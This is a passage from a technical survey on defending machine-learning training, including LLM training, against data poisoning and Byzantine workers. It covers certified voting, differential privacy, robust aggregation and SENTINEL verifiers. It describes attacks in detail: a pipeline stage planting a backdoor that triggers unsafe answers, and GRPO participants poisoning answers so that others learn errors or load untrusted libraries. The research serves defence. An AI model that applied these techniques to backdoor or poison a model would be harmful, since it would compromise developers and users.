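The argument does not depend on the shape of the loss or the kind of poison, so it applies to neural networks and to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. The certificate shows only that a limited amount of poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

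This certificate counts examples, as the experiments on language models suggest a guarantee should, but it requires many models when the count is large. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning label needs a lead of about 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models. If a corpus of 260 billion tokens were split among them, each would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the whole corpus would be enough for one with 13 billion. Total computation would fall, but each model would be far weaker.

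The certificate also rests on the worst-case assumption that one poisoned document can change a model's vote. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to install the backdoor. If 100 were also too few for models with 26 million parameters, 250 poisoned documents could corrupt at most two of the 500 models.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, they could do so against only nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models. Further gains may be limited. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, and each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible, partition voting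 is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

If every worker helps to train every model, a single Byzantine worker can defeat this scheme by corrupting all the votes. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) solves this by dividing the workers, rather than the examples, into groups. The server assigns each worker to a group according to its user ID, which the worker cannot change after registration. Each group trains its own model, so a Byzantine worker can affect only one model, whatever it sends. A 70-to-30 vote therefore withstands 20 Byzantine workers, or 19 if ties go against the winner. The server must assign the workers and count the votes.

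With 1,000 workers in 500 groups, Cao and colleagues guaranteed 81% accuracy on handwritten digits against any attack by 100 workers. Each group trained its own model on about two workers' data, which is enough for an easy task. For a phone keyboard, the number of models becomes the problem. If 0.01% of a billion phones were hijacked, the server would need at least 200,000 models to outvote them, each trained by about 5,000 phones.

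FLCert does not protect against a contaminated source that supplies some of every worker's data, because the poison then reaches every group. An operator who owns the data can assign both examples and machines to groups, so that each contributes to only one model. The winner of a 70-to-30 vote then stays the same under any mix of up to 20 added examples and hijacked machines, or up to 19 if ties go against the winner.

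### Limiting influence with random noise

Differential privacy, a technique designed to protect personal data, also limits poisoning. It requires that no single example have much effect on the probability of any result. Formally, a training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

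S can be the set of models with a backdoor that a particular trigger activates. Applying the inequality once for each of k poisoned examples shows that these examples can multiply the probability of training such a model by at most e^(kε). The table gives the upper limit on this probability, assuming it would be 0.1% with clean training data.

| ε | 1 poisoned example | 10 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
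| 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.27% | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | 0.27% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Many practical methods satisfy a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right side of the inequality. For k examples, this adds δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the limit. With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, that is about 171δ, so δ must be very small too.

To achieve differential privacy, the training program clips each example's gradient and adds enough random noise to the average to mask the effect of any one example. A version for federated learning clips each worker's whole update, so k refers to workers instead of examples. The limit also holds for k Byzantine workers if the server itself clips the updates and adds the noise.

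The same noise still masks far fewer hijacked workers than poisoned examples. Suppose that n workers hold m examples each and use all of them in every round. Honest workers clip each example's gradient to length C, and the server clips each worker's message to the same length. One poisoned example can then move the server's average by at most 2C/(nm), while one hijacked worker can move it by 2C/n. If each worker holds 1,000 examples, noise that masks 1,000 poisoned examples masks only one hijacked worker.

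The main drawback is lower accuracy, because the noise affects every parameter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the version for whole workers on next-word prediction, with 1,000 workers per round. Backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the workers. Stronger clipping and noise stopped the backdoors but also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Sun and colleagues added less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee requires. This noise helped block the attacks they tested with little loss of accuracy, but without the guarantee, a better attack might succeed.

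*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that made a classifier mislabel one chosen image by slightly altering 0.1% of its training images. Strong differential privacy was also the only existing defence that partly worked against this attack. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, the noise needed in the average shrinks as the data set grows, so the noise does less harm to the model. But ε must still be very small, about 0.004, to keep the factor for 250 documents below 2.7.

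## Do the guarantees carry over to training large language models?

Most of the guarantees do not carry over directly, because training a large language model breaks several of their assumptions. Researchers have tested some defences on language models, but the proofs cover simpler settings than the experiments, and several defences have no proof.

| What the theorems assume | What happens in language-model training |
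|---|---|
| Many comparable workers | A run may contain only a few complete copies of the model |
| One complete gradient from each worker | A machine often holds only part of the model |
| A trusted server that holds the parameters | In open runs, outsiders may hold the parameters |
| Gradients of limited length, and often a convex loss | Clipping can limit the length, but the loss is not convex |
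| Plain gradient descent or momentum | Developers mostly use other optimizers, such as AdamW |

The theorems limit the error in the server's combined gradient, but how far that error moves the model's parameters depends on the optimizer. Suppose that the gradients for one parameter are usually about 0.001 and corrupted workers shift their average by another 0.001. In plain gradient descent, this error moves the parameter by only 0.001 times the learning rate. AdamW, like Adam, first divides the gradient by its usual size, about 0.001, so the same error moves the parameter by roughly the full learning rate. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) studies robust training with Muon, a newer optimizer that also transforms the momentum before each step.

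### Clusters with one owner and runs open to outsiders

In a cluster with a single owner, the owner acts as the trusted server, chooses the software and hands out the data. The main threats are intruders, faulty chips and data that was already bad when it arrived.

One bad chip can corrupt the whole gradient that its copy of the model produces. If each copy occupies 128 chips, a cluster of 16,000 chips produces 125 complete gradients. Five bad chips in five different copies corrupt 4% of those gradients, although they make up 0.03% of the chips.

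Open training runs accept machines that the organiser does not control. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes one that trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer GPUs and internet connections. Machines joined and left throughout, and no participant ever held the whole model.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports an open training run of a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants submitted updates after periods of local training, as in federated learning. On average, 24.4 participants were active in each step, and the run used submissions from 16.9 of them. A filter rejected work that looked poor or dishonest, such as a suspected copy of another participant's submission. The averages do not show how many participants were cheating. If all the unused submissions had been malicious,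 they would have made up 31% of the total, which is less than half. But because the run used only about 17 submissions per step, an attacker would have needed to get just nine past the filter to control a majority of those used.

### Robust rules for comparable updates

In federated fine-tuning, every participant trains the same parameters, so the server can compare their updates. The tests are still small. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tested its defence on text classification, using a single workstation and models of about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters.

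Model size can make a proven guarantee unattainable in practice. The strongest robust rules keep the distance between the server's result and the honest mean to order √(f/n) times the largest standard deviation in any direction. To do this, the server must find the direction in which the updates vary most, which takes too much computation for a language model. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) reports that two of these rules, Filtering and No-Regret, therefore miss their theoretical bounds at this scale. A third, RandEigen, examines random low-dimensional projections of the updates instead. Huang and colleagues consider it the best rule that reaches its bound in practice, but its guarantee covers at most 8.33% corrupted workers.

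Their paper reverses the usual threat model. The server is the adversary, and the honest clients want to be able to prove later that a model was trained on their text. Some clients train on text that contains a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that is detectable with a secret key. The server uses a robust rule to discard these clients' updates, which look like outliers.

In the main experiments, two of 30 clients watermarked their text, and each client's marked text made up 3.3% of the training data. The table gives p-values for models fine-tuned on a set of instructions and answers. A p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least as strong as the one observed in a model that never trained on the marked text. Huang and colleagues count a p-value below 0.05 as a detection.

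| Model | Ordinary watermark, plain averaging | Ordinary watermark, RandEigen | CamoMark, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 0.000002 | 0.41 | 0.017 |
| Qwen, 600 million | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.39 | 0.018 |
| LLaMA, 1 billion | 0.00000001 | 0.82 | 0.004 |

Huang and colleagues propose CamoMark, which keeps the marked text fixed but adjusts the numbers that represent its words inside the model until the resulting update resembles one from unmarked text. Each update carries only a weak signal, but it always points the same way and builds up over hundreds of rounds. When four clients used watermarks and pooled their keys, the p-value for Qwen fell to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The method failed on Pythia with three clients, where the p-value was 0.10.

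The theorem behind RandEigen limits the error in a single average but not the sum of such errors over many rounds, so these results do not contradict it. A malicious client might use the same leeway to plant a harmful behaviour, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

The experiments also show the downside of discarding honest outliers. RandEigen removed clients that were unusual only because their text was marked. When clients held different mixtures of two data sources, it discarded every update in some rounds. With CamoMark and RandEigen, Qwen's accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 27.9%, compared with 34.9% after plain averaging of unmarked data, although Huang and colleagues describe the loss of model quality with the two methods as minor.

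### When each machine holds only one stage

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages and puts each stage on a different machine. Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Go With The Flow*, describe three phases of training:

1. Forward pass: each stage processes the numbers it receives and sends the results, called activations, to the next stage. The last stage computes the loss.
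2. Backward pass: the stages send gradients with respect to the activations back in reverse order. Each stage uses them to compute the gradient for its own parameters.
3. Update: each machine changes the parameters of its own stage.

In that system, data nodes hold the text and run the first and last stages, while relay nodes run the stages in between. A relay node therefore cannot poison the text, but it can falsify what it passes on. The system recovers when machines crash or leave, but it has no defence against machines that send false results.

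A trimmed mean cannot filter out false activations. Different stages compute different things, and machines at the same stage process different texts, so even honest activations have no common value for the mean to estimate. If several pipelines run side by side, machines at the same stage average their parameter gradients, and a robust rule could replace that average. But a false activation can spoil the gradients at every stage of its pipeline, including those that honest machines compute. With 128 machines arranged in eight pipelines of 16 stages, four bad machines (3% of the total) in four different pipelines can spoil half of the gradients at every stage.

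### Checking the signals between stages

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifier machines between the stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps running averages of the activations and activation gradients. It compares every new message with the relevant average on four measures, including the mean absolute difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. If a message deviates much more than recent honest ones did, the verifier flags it and sends stored average gradients back through the affected pipeline. The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one.

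The operator must control the verifiers and the machines that run the first layer and the last two layers. All workers must also be honest for an initial period of training, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests. After that, fewer than half of the workers at each stage can be malicious.

Under these conditions, the paper gives a convergence theorem for gradient descent with momentum and a fixed detection threshold τ. Training approaches a region where the gradient is small, apart from the effect of ordinary noise. The undetected error in a stage's gradient is at most proportional to

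qGτ/(1 + q),

where q is the malicious share of workers at that stage and G measures how much the later stages can amplify a false activation. If 12 later stages can each double it, G contains a factor of 4,096, so the guarantee can be very weak for early stages.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that every sufficiently small falsification escapes detection, but the theorem requires the converse, that every falsification that escapes detection is small. For the mean absolute difference, the converse is easy to show, because if the false message and the honest one it replaces are both within τ of the running average, they are within 2τ of each other. But τ has to exceed the normal variation between honest batches, so a malicious worker can hide a falsification about as large as that variation.

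Another result in the paper concerns the honest majority at each stage. If the operator assigns workers to p stages at random, with d workers per stage, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the total number of malicious workers is at most

dp/2 − p√((d/2) · ln(p/ε)).

For 16 stages with eight workers each and ε = 0.05, this number is negative, so the result guarantees nothing. The formula is conservative, but if each worker is independently malicious with probability 25%, there is still about an 86% chance that at least one stage lacks an honest majority. The experiments avoided this problem by fixing the number of malicious workers at each stage.

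In the main tests, 128 workers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious. The table shows selected results.

| What the malicious workers sent | Malicious workers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations of zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
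| Activation gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Activation gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Activation gradients with 1% of signs changed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. When an attack escaped detection, the loss was 3.99 instead of 3.82, which corresponds to about 19% higher perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that such attacks have little effect, but this increase is not negligible. SENTINEL also caught every attacker in a test where the attackers knew the method and tried to drift away from the running average unnoticed.

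The results were less consistent on larger models. With 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In one test with 1.2 billion parameters, only 37.5% of the workers it identified as malicious actually were. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on about half a billion tokens, a thousandth of the amount used for Pluralis-8B.

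The theorem does not cover these experiments, because they used AdamW and thresholds that changed during training. It also assumes that workers are honest when they average their parameter gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with robust rules for that step and found that this had little effect on training. The attackers in that test tampered only with signals between stages, so the test does not show whether the combination withstands attacks on both the signals and the averaging.

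SENTINEL's main advantage over repeating the work is speed. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that training processes 12,966 tokens per second with SENTINEL, compared with 6,483 if a second worker repeats every computation. Repetition would catch every attack, while SENTINEL caught 87% of the malicious workers in the corresponding test. SENTINEL's verifiers need no GPUs and cost about $0.15 per hour each, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

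### A stage that changes its own parameters

In the parameter-server model, a worker can influence the parameters only through the gradients it sends, but a worker in a pipeline stores some of the parameters and can change them directly. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that this access is enough to plant a backdoor without changing the training data.

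In one experiment, researchers divided a language model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. An attacker who controlled only the second stage, and saw neither the text nor the model's answers, planted a backdoor to make the model respond unsafely when a trigger was present. After training, the model responded safely to about 80% of harmful requests without the trigger, but to only 6% with it. The loss on ordinary finance conversations hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests.

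The attacker must know the original model and which layers it controls, which is realistic when the model is public. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any defences. Their pipeline had only one worker per stage, so the experiment does not show how well the backdoor would survive averaging with honest copies of that stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to prevent disruption of training, and they treat backdoors as out of scope.

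### When the message is itself training data

In some forms of distributed training, the machines do not exchange gradients. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which a model answers each question several times and a program scores the answers. Several machines can share this work by exchanging answers as text, and each then updates its own model.

For each answer to a question, GRPO computes (r − μ)/s, where r is the answer's score and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all answers to that question. This value determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The same value applies to every token in an answer, so training also reinforces any irrelevant sentence in a correct answer.

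Here the two adversaries are nearly the same. A hijacked machine can send only text, which becomes training data for all the other machines. It differs from an ordinary poisoner mainly in that it can write new text in every round. Discarding answers with unusual scores would not help, because poisoned answers can be correct, and because the rule would also discard the few unusually high-scoring answers that training depends on early on.

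*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested four attacks on models with 1.5 billion parameters, with one malicious participant out of four. It also tested two defences. The first rejects an answer if any token is not among the shared model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The second uses a separate language model with 14 billion parameters to judge each answer.

| What the honest models learned | Effect without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
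|---|---|---|---|
| To insert an irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To make a particular arithmetic error | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Error spread until about step 50, then faded |
| To load an untrusted code library | More than 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

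No theorem supports either defence, and the attackers did not adapt to them. The judge also rejected about a quarter of the honest, high-quality solutions in a separate test. A larger judge accepted 96% of those solutions, but it also accepted 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, compared with about 4% for the smaller judge.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the machines divide the questions. The phrase attack, tested with all machines answering the same questions, failed once the malicious share became very low. But reducing that share hardly weakened the arithmetic attack when each machine chose its own questions, because the attacker supplied all the answers to the questions it chose.

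A stronger defence is possible if all participants hold the same model. Each would publish the random seed it used to generate its answers and use software that gives identical results on every machine, such as the library that Arun and colleagues wrote for Verde. Any other participant could then regenerate an answer and reject it if any token differed. Blagoev and colleagues proposed this check but did not build it.
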